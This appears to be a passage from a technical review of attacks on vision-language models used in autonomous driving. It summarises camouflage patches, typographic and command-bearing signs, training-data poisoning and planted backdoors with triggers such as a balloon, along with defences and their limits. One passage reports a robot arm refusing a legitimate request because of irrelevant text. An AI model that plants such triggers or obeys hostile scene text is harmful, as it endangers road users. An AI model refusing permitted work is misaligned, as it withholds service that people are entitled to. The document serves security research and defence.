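Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence about a driving model's encoder in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They computed a pattern covering the whole body of a car, rendered the car in CARLA, and asked Dolphins about the images. Unlike the roadside patches, the pattern was computed with full access to the model, to push the model's internal vectors as far as possible from those for the same car with ordinary paint.

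Targeting only the encoder's output gave an average success rate of 38%. Targeting only the connecting layer's output gave 42%, and targeting both gave 45%. Further changes made the pattern work better from different distances and angles, raising the rate to 54%. A random pattern scored 0%, so a strange-looking car alone did not cause the errors. Disturbing the encoder's output was therefore enough to cause many of them. This doesn't establish that the encoder is the only weak part, or that contrastive training made it weak.

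The attack's success rate averaged 54% but varied widely between tasks. It succeeded on 78% of planning questions, 56% of questions about what road users would do next, and 28% of questions about what was in the scene. As with the highway barrier, the model's plan could be wrong even when it described the scene correctly.

The camera angles make the result hard to apply to a real road. All the test views looked down on the car by at least 22.5 degrees, which at 10 m puts the camera almost 4 m above the point it is aimed at. The attack was weakest at the lowest angle, and a dashboard camera usually views the car ahead from an even lower one. The success rate also fell from 78% at 5 m to 56% at 10 m. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their attack works mainly with full access to the model. They measured only wrong answers, and no vehicle moved in response.

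### Tests in which a vehicle moved

Zhang and colleagues connected Dolphins to a test vehicle and told it to go straight. The vehicle left its intended path in 7 of 10 runs with altered camera images and in none of 10 runs with unaltered images. The system warned and braked within half a second in only 2 of those 7 runs.

The vehicle moved incorrectly, but the researchers added the alteration digitally, after the camera took the picture. A real attacker would need access to the camera feed to do the same, and someone with that access might have simpler ways to interfere with the vehicle. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a person at the roadside could do.

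Wang and colleagues tested printed patches with two small robotic vehicles on a hand-built track. They attached the patches to a stop sign and to another small vehicle in the way. Dolphins processed the camera images and produced commands such as "Keep going straight", which a second language model, LLaMA, turned into wheel speeds and steering angles. Neither model had been trained for the task.

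The vehicles completed 13 of 18 runs without the patches and 2 of 18 with them. If the runs were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. One vehicle drove past the stop sign, and another crashed into the vehicle carrying a patch. The vehicles acted on the models' wrong advice, although nobody had interfered with the camera.

These results are limited evidence about full-sized cars. The system failed in 5 of 18 runs without any attack, so it was already unreliable. A patch on a stop sign also changes how the sign looks, and the researchers don't report a test with an ordinary sticker of the same size. They drove the vehicles with Dolphins and LLaMA alone, although both vehicles also carried radar. A production car could use radar to brake for an obstacle that the model ignored.

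Wang and colleagues also attacked LMDrive while it was driving in CARLA. Altered camera images lowered its driving score from 49.3 to 40.0. This score combines distance completed with penalties for dangerous behaviour. The share of each route it completed fell only from 59.3% to 54.6%. In one run, the car turned left instead of going straight and hit a fence.

This loss of about a fifth of the driving score is much smaller than the rates of wrong advice in the two patch studies. The attacks and the models differ, and LMDrive also has LiDAR, which altered camera images do not affect. But the result shows why the share of frames with bad recommendations cannot be used as a measure of the share of drives that end in a crash, because a car may recover from some bad decisions but hit someone after a single one at the wrong moment.

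### Small patches on general models

*PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested a different error, in which the model reports a stop sign that isn't there. A car that brakes suddenly for such a sign can be hit from behind. The study used 992 street images and 12 general models. A patch covering about 1% of the image was meant to make the model name a stop sign as the object most likely to affect the next driving decision.

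The patches had a success rate of 40.3% on GPT-4o, 38.4% on LLaVA-1.6, 17.7% on OpenAI's o3 and 10.9% on Qwen2.5-VL-max. The rate was zero for every model on unaltered images. Guo and colleagues computed the patches using only CLIP-type encoders, yet LLaVA-1.6, which contains a CLIP encoder, was no easier to mislead than GPT-4o, whose encoder OpenAI has not published. Again, the presence of a known CLIP encoder did not predict which model would be the most vulnerable.

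All of these results are wrong answers from models, and no vehicle was involved. Guo and colleagues left out Dolphins and DriveLM, arguing that such models work only in narrow settings and are unrepresentative. That makes the study more informative about general models but less informative about cars. The paper emphasizes physical patches, but its success rates come from edited image files. The researchers also tried ten real street scenes and show one successful example, but they give no success rate for these scenes. The changes inside the patch were limited to 16/255, subtle enough that a printer or camera could lose some of them.

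### Altered video

Driving models such as Dolphins can take several frames at once, so a single bad frame might do little harm if the others are clear. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, altered driving videos to disturb both the individual frames and the relationship between them. They tested the attack on clips from the BDD100K and nuScenes datasets.

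| Model | BDD100K, % success | nuScenes, % success |
|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA 7B | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 84.2 | 96.5 |
| Dolphins | 46.2 | 47.1 |

On nuScenes, altering only the individual frames succeeded in 57.6%, 64.7% and 37.6% of cases against the three models, respectively. Also altering the changes between frames raised the success rate against all three, so giving a model more frames is not a reliable defence by itself.

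The measure of success is a serious problem here because it can count harmless rewording as a success and miss a dangerous error. Bin Jahlan and colleagues compared the descriptions of the original and altered videos by how many words they shared. "A car waits at a red light" and "the vehicle has stopped at the traffic signal" describe the same scene but share only one of their 12 distinct words, an overlap of 0.08. "The light is red" and "the light is green" share three of five, or 0.6, although confusing them could be fatal.

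Dolphins' lower rate may therefore mean that it resists the attack better, or that its wording varies less. The researchers altered the video files digitally and measured only descriptions, so the study does not show whether a vehicle would have driven differently.

### What the defences achieved

Cleaning the camera image has given mixed results. Wang and colleagues tried several methods against their digital attack. The best for Dolphins was NRP, a network that removes noise from images. It raised Dolphins' score from 34.7 to 39.6, recovering about half of the loss. NRP recovered about 80% of the loss on LMDrive but only 6% on DriveLM. JPEG compression lowered Dolphins' score further, to 31.8, probably because it removed useful detail along with the noise. Adding safety instructions to the text prompt recovered less than a tenth of Dolphins' loss.

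Defenses designed for patches can work better against them than general ones. Guo and colleagues found that one such defense, PAD, reduced their attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 40.3% to 16.8%, while JPEG compression reduced it only to 33.9%. On Llama 3.2, PAD reduced the rate from 37.2% to 12.2%. These tests do not show how well a patch designed to get past PAD would work, or how often PAD removes something the driver needs to see, such as a real road sign.

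A manufacturer could run several driving models and act on their combined recommendation. Fernandez and colleagues report that this lowered attack success by 12.7 percentage points for Dolphins, 8.3 for OmniDrive and 15.2 for LeapVAD, and that 58% to 64% of attacks still succeeded. These figures are inconsistent, because subtracting the reductions from the crosswalk rates leaves 63.3%, 76.1% and 56.5%. The paper also doesn't explain how it combined the predictions, and the choice of method makes a large difference.

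Suppose that each of three models gives the unsafe recommendation in 65% of frames, roughly the average for transferred patches, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3 \times 0.65^2 \times 0.35 + 0.65^3 \approx 0.72$$

If the three models each erred 65% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote would be wrong more often than a single model. If the car accelerated only when all three recommended it, the unsafe rate would fall to 0.65³, or 27%. However, the models all process the same patch, so their errors probably coincide to some extent. If they always erred together, the rate would stay at 65%. Requiring unanimous agreement would also make the car brake unnecessarily more often.

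Checks over time are meant to catch brief errors, for example by letting the car act only when several consecutive frames agree. In the comparison study, the longest unbroken run of bad recommendations averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames (roughly three to four seconds), depending on the model and scene. At 30 km/h, a car travels 25 m in three seconds. Fernandez and colleagues reasonably argue that a rule requiring three to five frames to agree would fail, but they did not test such a rule.

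Another problem is that the highway frame counts do not match the stated speed and sampling interval. The display comes into view at about 80 m, and a car at 85 km/h covers that distance in 3.4 seconds, long enough for only seven frames at half-second intervals. Yet the paper reports 8 to 12 frames per run, and an average of 7.8 consecutive frames for LeapVAD. Either the car was slower than stated or the sampling was different, so the durations in seconds are uncertain too.

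A check that tracks objects over time might work better than one that waits for agreement. The patches mostly failed beyond 30 m, so a model may have correctly reported the pedestrian before the attack took effect. Tracking software could keep the pedestrian on record and block acceleration until another sensor confirms that the road is clear. This would not help if someone stepped out after the patch had taken effect. It would also not help on the highway, where the models often reported the barrier but still recommended turning towards it. There, the planner would need to check the recommended path against the barrier's measured position.

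## Written words that mislead a model, from labelled fruit to road signs

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI put a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Misleading a model with readable words in the image became known as a typographic attack. Unlike the computed patches in the CARLA tests, a typographic attack can require only a pen and paper.

CLIP's lead over DINO on questions about text suggested that CLIP probably learned to read because captions often repeat words visible in the photograph. In most web photographs, a written word appears with the thing it names. A tin labelled "tomatoes", for example, usually contains tomatoes. The word is therefore good evidence of the object, and training does little to teach the encoder the exceptions.

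A small shift in similarity can change CLIP's answer. Suppose a photograph of a clock has a similarity of 0.26 to "clock" and 0.21 to "taxi" (the values are invented). At a temperature of 0.01, the lowest that CLIP's training allowed, the softmax gives "clock" a probability of 99.3%. If adding a note that reads "taxi" raises the second similarity to 0.28 and leaves the first unchanged, "taxi" gets a probability of 88%.

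### The weakness in complete models

Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, tested whether LVLMs have the same weakness. They took 1,570 images with multiple-choice questions and printed a wrong answer on each image, such as the name of another object or a different number. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Task | LLaVA-1.5, no word | LLaVA-1.5, word added | InstructBLIP, no word | InstructBLIP, word added |
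|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object | 97.8 | 35.6 | 97.8 | 66.4 |
| Naming a colour | 89.5 | 59.5 | 86.8 | 59.5 |
| Counting | 74.4 | 40.0 | 84.2 | 58.4 |
| Reasoning | 88.3 | 45.7 | 83.3 | 59.4 |

Both models contain CLIP-type encoders, so the results are consistent with an inherited weakness, but they don't show which part of the model fails. Cheng and colleagues therefore also tested CLIP by itself on 500 images with added words. At first CLIP could choose between only two captions, "an image of" the object and "an image of" the thing the word named. They then added captions that mentioned both, such as a cat with the word "dog" written on it. Accuracy rose by a reported 30% for a smaller CLIP model and 58% for a larger one.

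CLIP's vector evidently represented both the object and the word, but none of the captions in the original test described the combination. Cheng and colleagues go too far in concluding that the encoder itself is not flawed, because their fuller captions included the added word. Developers of a driving system cannot supply such captions, because they do not know in advance what someone will write beside the road.

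### The same photographs with the writing covered

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, *SCAM*, from real photographs. Nine people took 1,162 pictures of objects, each with an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note. The researchers made a second set by covering the writing with the note's own colour, so each pair differs only in the word. The model has to choose between the object and the written word, and guessing scores 50%.

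| Encoder | Training data | Word covered, % correct | Word visible, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | OpenAI's | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1 | 62.5 |
| CLIPA ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | DataComp-1B | 99.6 | 74.8 |
| SigLIP So400m, 384 pixels | WebLI | 99.7 | 85.4 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, filtered by caption | 98.4 | 91.8 |

The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 chose the written word about two times in three. Across 99 encoders, misleading words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points. Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear link between this drop and network size, but the training data made a large difference.

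Some of the encoders that resist the words may be unable to read them. A ViT-B/32 encoder trained on about 128 million image-caption pairs from DataComp scored 89.8% with the words covered and 90.6% with them visible, so the writing did not lower its score. The same network trained on about 13 billion pairs, counting repeats, scored 98.9% with the words covered and 79.3% with them visible. The extra training made it better at recognising objects and probably also taught it to read.

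The weakness can also spread through training data. A ViT-B/16 encoder trained on image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches scored 71.2% with the words visible, while the same network trained on the unfiltered collection scored 88.7%. CLIP probably rates images highly when they display the words of their own captions, so filtering with CLIP selects images that train an encoder to read. If so, an encoder could acquire the weakness from CLIP without containing any of CLIP's weights.

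### Larger language models resist better

The same photographs produced very different results in complete LVLMs:

| LVLM | Word covered, % correct | Word visible, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
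| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the smaller LLaVA and Gemma 3 models fail because they rely on weak encoders, particularly OpenAI's. But the three Gemma 3 models share one frozen SigLIP encoder, so the encoder cannot explain the 30-point gap between the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions. Public SigLIP encoders of the same type also scored above 80% on their own, far better than the 12-billion-parameter model.

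The LLaVA results support the same conclusion. All three versions start from OpenAI's encoder design and weights, but the largest chose the object in 84.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for the encoder when it matched images with captions. The encoder's vectors must still have contained a good deal of information about the object, which the larger language model could use.

Westerhoff and colleagues also trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 with the CLIPA encoder from the table above, keeping the language model and training data the same. This version scored 45.5% with the words visible, compared with 54.7% for the original LLaVA-1.5, and 89.7% with the words covered, compared with 97.2%. CLIPA's 41-point lead in caption matching brought no benefit in the complete model.

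This was a single comparison with a small language model and no adjustment of the training settings, so a better-tuned version might perform well. LLaVA also uses patch vectors rather than CLIP's summary vector, which may have affected the result. CLIPA's summary vector may give words less weight while its patch vectors still describe them clearly. The evidence that LVLMs inherit this weakness is less firm than it is for tiny pixel changes, where Schlarmann and colleagues repaired much of the failure by replacing the encoder.

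### False statements in traffic scenes

In *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography* (2024), Chung, Gao and colleagues tested LLaVA, Qwen-VL, VILA and Imp on questions about traffic. They used 1,000 questions about real scenes from the LingoQA dataset and more than 300 questions about 100 images from a competition that used the CARLA simulator. A language model wrote a false answer to each question, and the researchers digitally added that answer to the image.

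They scored the attack by comparing each model's answers with its own answers to the unaltered images. The table shows the percentage that stayed exactly the same, so a low figure means a strong attack:

| Model | Real scenes | Counting objects in simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 31.9 | 19.5 |
| Imp | 52.4 | 19.0 |
| VILA | 47.4 | 17.0 |
| LLaVA | 50.5 | 34.5 |

As with the altered driving videos, this measure can count harmless rewording as a success, and the original answer may have been wrong. The counting results are easier to interpret because the answers are short, but Chung and colleagues do not report how often harmless text, such as a shop name, changed the models' counts.

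In one test, added words left only 7.0% of answers unchanged, while pixel changes of up to 16/255, made using CLIP, left 36.7% unchanged. The words also altered the picture less overall. The models' advice changed as well as their descriptions, and some of it was dangerous. In one case, Qwen-VL first gave advice that could have been fatal, then reconsidered it while reasoning about the danger. None of these tests involved a vehicle.

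### Signs that give commands

In *CHAI* (command hijacking against embodied AI), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used signs meant to change what a machine does. Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine. The researchers searched for effective signs by querying GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, an open LVLM with 8 billion parameters, without using either model's weights.

They tested the LVLM on three tasks using simulated or recorded images: answering DriveLM's chain of questions about a traffic scene and recommending an action, choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing, and helping a drone find a particular car. They also printed signs and photographed them in two arrangements with the camera of a small robotic vehicle. The table gives the percentage of images for which the model gave the output the attacker wanted. They used none of the images in the first three rows to design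 the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Drone landing | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Finding a car | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Small vehicle, first arrangement | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Small vehicle, second arrangement | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

The effect on GPT-4o is large in every row. For InternVL2.5, the driving result is much weaker than it looks because the model gave the unsafe answer for a third of the images even without a sign. Adding the sign raised that rate by 18 percentage points, but each of the two rates has a stated uncertainty of about 15 points.

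At least for the drones, the attack depended on what the sign said as well as how conspicuous it was. When Burbano and colleagues optimised a sign's appearance but not its wording, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 72.8% to 6.3% for landing and from 92.0% to zero for finding a car. In driving, the rate fell only from 84.2% to 58.3%, but there the replacement words came from the attack's own vocabulary. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked in examples from the driving task.

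Burbano and colleagues define success for the small vehicle as making it move forward and collide with an obstacle, but they describe an evaluation based on photographs, so the rates appear to count commands, not collisions. Their closed-loop landing simulation is better evidence about movement. The simulated drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs with a sign.

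Text can cause trouble by delaying a model's decision, even without changing it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies words in a scene that make a robot's model reason for longer. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres during each second of delay.

### Misreading the scene and obeying the sign

Written words caused both CLIP's mistake with the apple and GPT-4o's mistake with the small vehicle, but at different points in the system. CLIP misread the picture because the word outweighed the object. In the vehicle test, one of GPT-4o's answers correctly reported the vehicle ahead, the words on the sign and the risk of a collision, but then told the small vehicle to go forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. The encoder had evidently passed on everything the language model needed, but the language model still followed the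 sign.

A better encoder can make a model more likely to follow the text on a sign. The signs worked better on GPT-4o than on InternVL2.5, and Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better text recognition.

GPT-4o's explanation is only suggestive, because a language model can give reasons that had little to do with its decision. A more direct test is to type the words into the prompt instead of showing them in the picture, so that the vision encoder doesn't process them. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) compared hostile instructions in these two forms. Typed instructions were about five times as effective as instructions in images against GPT-4o and about twice as effective against Claude. The two forms worked about equally well against Qwen3-VL and Mistral's model. When a typed instruction succeeds, the language model has followed it without any error by the encoder.

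The same comparison could identify misreading. A tester would show an LVLM an ordinary photograph of a clock and type the word "taxi" above the question. If the model still answers "clock", but answers "taxi" when the word is on a note in the photograph, the error probably comes from how it processes the image. The tester should also ask separately for the object, the written words and the recommended action. If the model identifies the object and the words correctly but recommends the wrong action, it has not misread the scene.

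A counting test by Chung and colleagues suggests that the models treated a false count written in the image mainly as information about the scene, rather than as a command. With a single false statement in the image, between 39.0% and 48.5% of answers stayed the same, depending on the model. When the researchers added words that presented the statement as an instruction, the range was 39.5% to 48.0%. In a test of recognising particular road users, however, the instruction-like wording strengthened the attack on all four models.

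Comparing models with the same encoder, as with Gemma 3, shows how much the language model contributes, while altering only the encoder's ability to read shows how much the encoder does. If the model then identifies the object correctly, the word had been masking information that the encoder still had. A driving model needs both experiments because it may misread one sign and obey another.

A repair for one of these failures may do nothing for the other. Even if the encoder represents both the apple and its label accurately, a language model that follows written commands can still follow one on the label. Training the language model not to follow such commands will not help if the encoder produces nearly the same vectors for a labelled apple as for an iPod.

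### Asking for a description first

The cheapest remedy is a fuller prompt. Cheng and colleagues tried several on LLaVA-1.5, using the same images as in their main test:

| What the prompt asks for | No word, % correct | Word added, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| The letter of the answer only | 87.3 | 45.2 |
| Attention to colours, shapes and composition, then the letter | 88.6 | 57.0 |
| A description of the image before the answer | 93.4 | 69.3 |
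| A detailed description, then a second look for missed details | 92.3 | 74.0 |

The accuracy gap between ordinary and attacked images shrank from about 42 points to 18, and accuracy on ordinary images improved. The encoder's weights stayed the same, which is further evidence that its output contained more information about the object than LLaVA used in its short answers.

Westerhoff and colleagues added a sentence telling the models not to let typographic attacks fool them, but it made almost no difference. Their prompt still required a single-letter answer, so the models could not describe the picture first. However, describing the scene takes time, which a moving car may not have. It is also unlikely, by itself, to stop a model from obeying written words in the scene, since GPT-4o described the obstacle correctly before sending the small vehicle towards it.

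### Making the encoder read less

Other remedies change CLIP or its input. Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui introduced in 2023, learns a word-like vector and places it in front of the object names that CLIP compares with the image, without changing the vision encoder.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, instead looked for the parts of the encoder that process written words. They trained simple classifiers on the summary vector after each layer of several OpenCLIP encoders. By the last layer, the classifiers identified the added word more than 99% of the time. Information about the object built up gradually through the layers, while information about the word appeared suddenly in the second half.

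Each layer contains attention heads, small units that select which patches to draw information from. Hufe and colleagues ranked the heads by how strongly they drew on patches containing text. They then switched off heads one by one from the top of the ranking, so that those heads no longer contributed to the summary vector. They kept a change only if it improved accuracy on images with added words, and they stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point. They switched off between 8 and 29 heads, at most about 10% of the total.

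These are the results for the ViT-L encoder, in per cent:

| Version | Photographs with handwritten notes | ImageNet images with added words | Ordinary ImageNet images | Recognising words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | 51.9 | 79.8 | 65.8 |
| Defense-Prefix | 62.2 | – | 81.7 | – |
| Heads removed | 71.0 | 72.2 | 79.5 | 35.5 |
| Text blurred in the image | – | 75.1 | 79.5 | – |

Removing a few attention heads recovered many of the correct answers, so in these encoders the word was outweighing an object that the encoder could recognise. Defense-Prefix did better on another set of handwritten notes, 82.8% to 60.6%. Hufe and colleagues ran Defense-Prefix themselves, and its developers might have tuned it differently.

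Separate software can find the text in an image and blur it before the encoder receives the image, so CLIP itself needs no change. Blurring beat Dyslexify on images with added words for all five encoder sizes, but it has to run on every image, whereas Dyslexify removes attention heads only once.

Most of this protection may not carry over to an LVLM. Defense-Prefix works through CLIP's text network, which LLaVA and similar models don't use. Dyslexify protects the summary vector, but LLaVA uses the patch vectors, which can still pass the words to the language model. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and did not test a complete LVLM. Blurring would work with any LVLM, but it would also remove the writing on road signs.

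### A vehicle must still read real signs

The fall in word recognition from 65.8% to 35.5% is a serious problem for driving. Drivers have to read speed limits, diversions and temporary warnings, and the words on a roadworks sign may not appear on any map. Hufe and colleagues say their altered encoders are unsuitable for tasks that benefit from reading. They recommend the encoders for safety-critical uses where the danger of misleading text outweighs the value of reading it, but driving does not fit that description.

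Text can also cause errors in robots, which may ignore relevant words or act on irrelevant ones. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) demonstrates both errors with a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. In the first demonstration, a user told the arm to pack a toy, and it moved the toy despite a handwritten note warning that the paint was still wet. In the second, irrelevant words in a nearby artwork made it refuse a legitimate request. The researchers' own system, which checks whether text in the scene is relevant to the task, handled both cases correctly, but two demonstrations don't establish how reliable it is.

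Models that read text better can also be better at resisting misleading words. LLaVA-1.6 34B scored 69.3% on TextVQA, compared with 63.8% and 65.2% for two 7-billion-parameter versions, and it also resisted the handwritten notes much better. However, Westerhoff and colleagues cite another study that found the opposite relation.

A planner could limit the damage by checking text in the scene before acting on it. It could compare a speed limit with map data, require other evidence before accepting that a road is clear, and refuse to let any sign override a measured obstacle. The last rule would have blocked the command to the small vehicle in CHAI, whether the model had misread the scene or obeyed the sign. It would not stop someone from halting traffic with a false warning, and a car that ignored unconfirmed warnings might drive into real roadworks.

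Tests therefore need valid signs as well as misleading ones. *LIBERO-VIFO* (2026) examines how well robot VLAs follow eight types of visual cue, including signs, and whether following them is safe. A comparable driving test could show the same junction with a genuine diversion sign, with an advertisement containing a command, and with no text. It would score the car's path in each case, because a model that ignored all writing would pass the advertisement test but miss the diversion.

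## Hidden triggers in encoders and driving models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model works normally until a chosen trigger appears in the image, and then does what the attacker decided in advance. Unlike backdoors, patches and misleading signs work on models that nobody has tampered with.

A backdoor can enter a driving model at three points. The first is the web data used to train the encoder. Anyone who posts images and captions online may contribute to this data, but they have no control over the rest of the training. The second is the published file of encoder weights. Its publisher, or someone who uploads an altered copy, can change the encoder's behaviour directly but does not know which models others will build on it. The third is the later fine-tuning on driving data, when whoever supplies the data or the finished model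 can link a trigger to a driving decision. The driving model inherits the backdoor from the encoder only in the first two cases.

### Three hundred pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested the first route. They took Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million image-caption pairs from the web, added pairs with a small visual pattern in the image and a misleading caption, and trained CLIP-type models on the result. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the set, the backdoor worked about half the time when the model classified images by matching them with class names. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall measurably. Earlier attacks of this kind on networks trained with labels had required poisoning about 1% of the data.

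Making the model misclassify one particular photograph took even less. Three poisoned pairs in 3 million succeeded 40% of the time.

The contrastive loss may explain why so few pairs are enough. If a pattern appears only with captions about one subject, it strongly predicts which caption belongs to the image, so an encoder can lower its loss by giving the pattern a lot of weight. In these models, adding the pattern to two unrelated photographs raised their similarity from a normal value of about 0.1 to 0.78, so the pattern outweighed most of what the photographs showed.

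OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs, and 0.01% of that is 40,000. This figure assumes that an attacker needs a constant share of the data, which the experiments only partly support. When Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and enlarged the training set from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, the backdoor stayed about equally strong, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, it stayed strong up to 1 million pairs and weakened at 2 million. Different readings of these results lead to very different numbers for CLIP:

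| What stays constant as the training set grows | Poisoned pairs among 400 million |
|---|---|
| The number of poisoned pairs (300) | 300 |
| The share at which 75 pairs began to fail (0.00375% to 0.0075%) | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| The share in the main experiment (0.01%) | 40,000 |

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports a higher success rate for attacks on single photographs with 1 million training pairs than with 3 million, so the share probably matters to some extent. But CLIP also used batches 32 times larger than these models did, and its biggest networks were roughly ten times larger. Carlini and Terzis found larger networks easier to backdoor, at least up to 30 million parameters. They considered training on larger datasets for this comparison too expensive, so the number for CLIP remains a guess.

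It is also uncertain how strongly such a backdoor would affect an LVLM. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor that worked when CLIP matched images with class names could fail when a newly trained classifier used the same encoder's vectors. An LVLM uses the encoder in a third way, passing its patch vectors through a projector.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tried two data-poisoning attacks on CLIP encoders and measured how closely the vectors of images with the trigger resembled the vector of a chosen target image. The average similarity rose by at most about 0.03. Poisoned captions apparently give an attacker little control over the details captured in the encoder's vectors. They might still make an LVLM name the wrong object, which this measurement does not test.

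### An altered encoder inside LLaVA

Liu and Zhang got much further by changing the encoder's weights directly. Their method, BadVision, altered the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 so that any image with a certain faint pattern produced nearly the same vectors as a target image. In one example, LLaVA correctly described a bus at a stop, but when the pattern was added to the image, it reported a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the Mona Lisa.

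These are the results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters:

| Test | Original encoder | Altered encoder, no trigger | Altered encoder, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, score | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 |
| VQAv2 questions, % correct | 78.5 | 78.4 | 35.1 |
| GQA questions, % correct | 62.3 | 61.7 | 34.4 |

With the trigger, LLaVA described the target image in 100% of cases on all five image collections. A pattern of the same strength, computed for the unaltered encoder, succeeded in 10% to 53% of cases, so ordinary fragility explains only part of the result. (The question scores stay above 30% largely because more than a third of the questions have yes-or-no answers, which a model can guess.)

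The altered encoder also gave a success rate of 100% in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, without further backdoor training. An encoder from the EVA family, altered in the same way, gave rates of 98% to 99% in MiniGPT-4, another LVLM. The weakness is inherited, since the attacker changed only the encoder and the failure appeared in LVLMs with different language models.

The backdoor can survive later training. If the developer freezes the encoder, its weights don't change. Training the encoder on clean images changes its weights and might remove the backdoor, but those images never contain the trigger, so the loss doesn't directly penalize the response to it. After Liu and Zhang fine-tuned the altered CLIP encoder with three passes through 30,000 clean photographs, the backdoor still succeeded in about 94% of cases.

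That was far less training than Qwen3-VL's encoder received, and a backdoor that survives training on 30,000 photographs may not survive a much longer training run.

The trigger in this study is also poorly suited to use on the road. It changes colour values across the whole image by up to 8/255, so the attacker would need access to the camera feed. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that ordinary image processing could destroy it. Their only evidence on driving is one example with LLaVA, a general-purpose model. For an image of a vehicle stopped at a red light, LLaVA's output was advice to slow down. Adding the trigger changed the output to a statement that the road was clear and the car could keep its speed.

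### The red balloon

An attacker who controls the fine-tuning can use an everyday object as the trigger. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with BadVLMDriver, an attack described in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 on street scenes from nuScenes so that a chosen object in view triggered advice to brake or accelerate suddenly.

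They tested each version on 1,000 other nuScenes images, with the object added by image-editing software. The table shows the percentage of images for which the model gave the planted advice.

| Trigger object | LLaVA-1.5, brake | LLaVA-1.5, accelerate | MiniGPT-4, brake | MiniGPT-4, accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 89.3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 66.8 |
| Balloon | 80.4 | 89.5 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
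| Football | 70.5 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 66.4 |
| Rose | 67.6 | 70.1 | 57.1 | 60.7 |
| Fire hydrant | 65.3 | 57.8 | 65.2 | 64.7 |

In the best-known result, LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of 100 real photographs of people holding a balloon. These photographs matter more than the larger test because the researchers made that test's images with the same editing software as the training images, and the model might have learned to recognise traces of the editing. The high rate on real photographs makes that unlikely as the main explanation, at least for the balloon.

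Without the object, the models gave the planted advice for 0% to 3.7% of images. Their general ability hardly changed. LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 79.8% to between 79.6% and 79.7%, so a buyer who ran only standard tests would not notice the planted behavior.

However, false alarms could expose the backdoor on the road. Ni and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 1.1% for the balloon trigger and sudden acceleration in their main results, but 0.3% elsewhere in the paper. If a model made one independent recommendation per second, it would wrongly recommend sudden acceleration about every minute and a half at the higher rate, or every five and a half minutes at the lower rate. A long test drive would probably reveal a problem, though not necessarily its cause.

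The backdoor did not come from LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder, which stayed frozen while fine-tuning changed only the projector and the language model. In MiniGPT-4 the language model was frozen too, which probably places the backdoor in the connecting layer. The encoder correctly represented the balloon in the scene, and the later components turned this into bad advice. Replacing the encoder with a clean one would therefore not help, and one that recognised balloons better might make the trigger more reliable.

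Further training on 3,000 clean driving images did bring the success rate down to almost zero when the trigger was the football. In Liu and Zhang's test, a backdoor in the encoder survived training on ten times as many photographs. These results don't establish that a backdoor in the language side is easier to remove than one in the encoder, because the two studies used different triggers, data and training methods, and neither tested both locations.

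The study measured written recommendations, and no vehicle moved in response.

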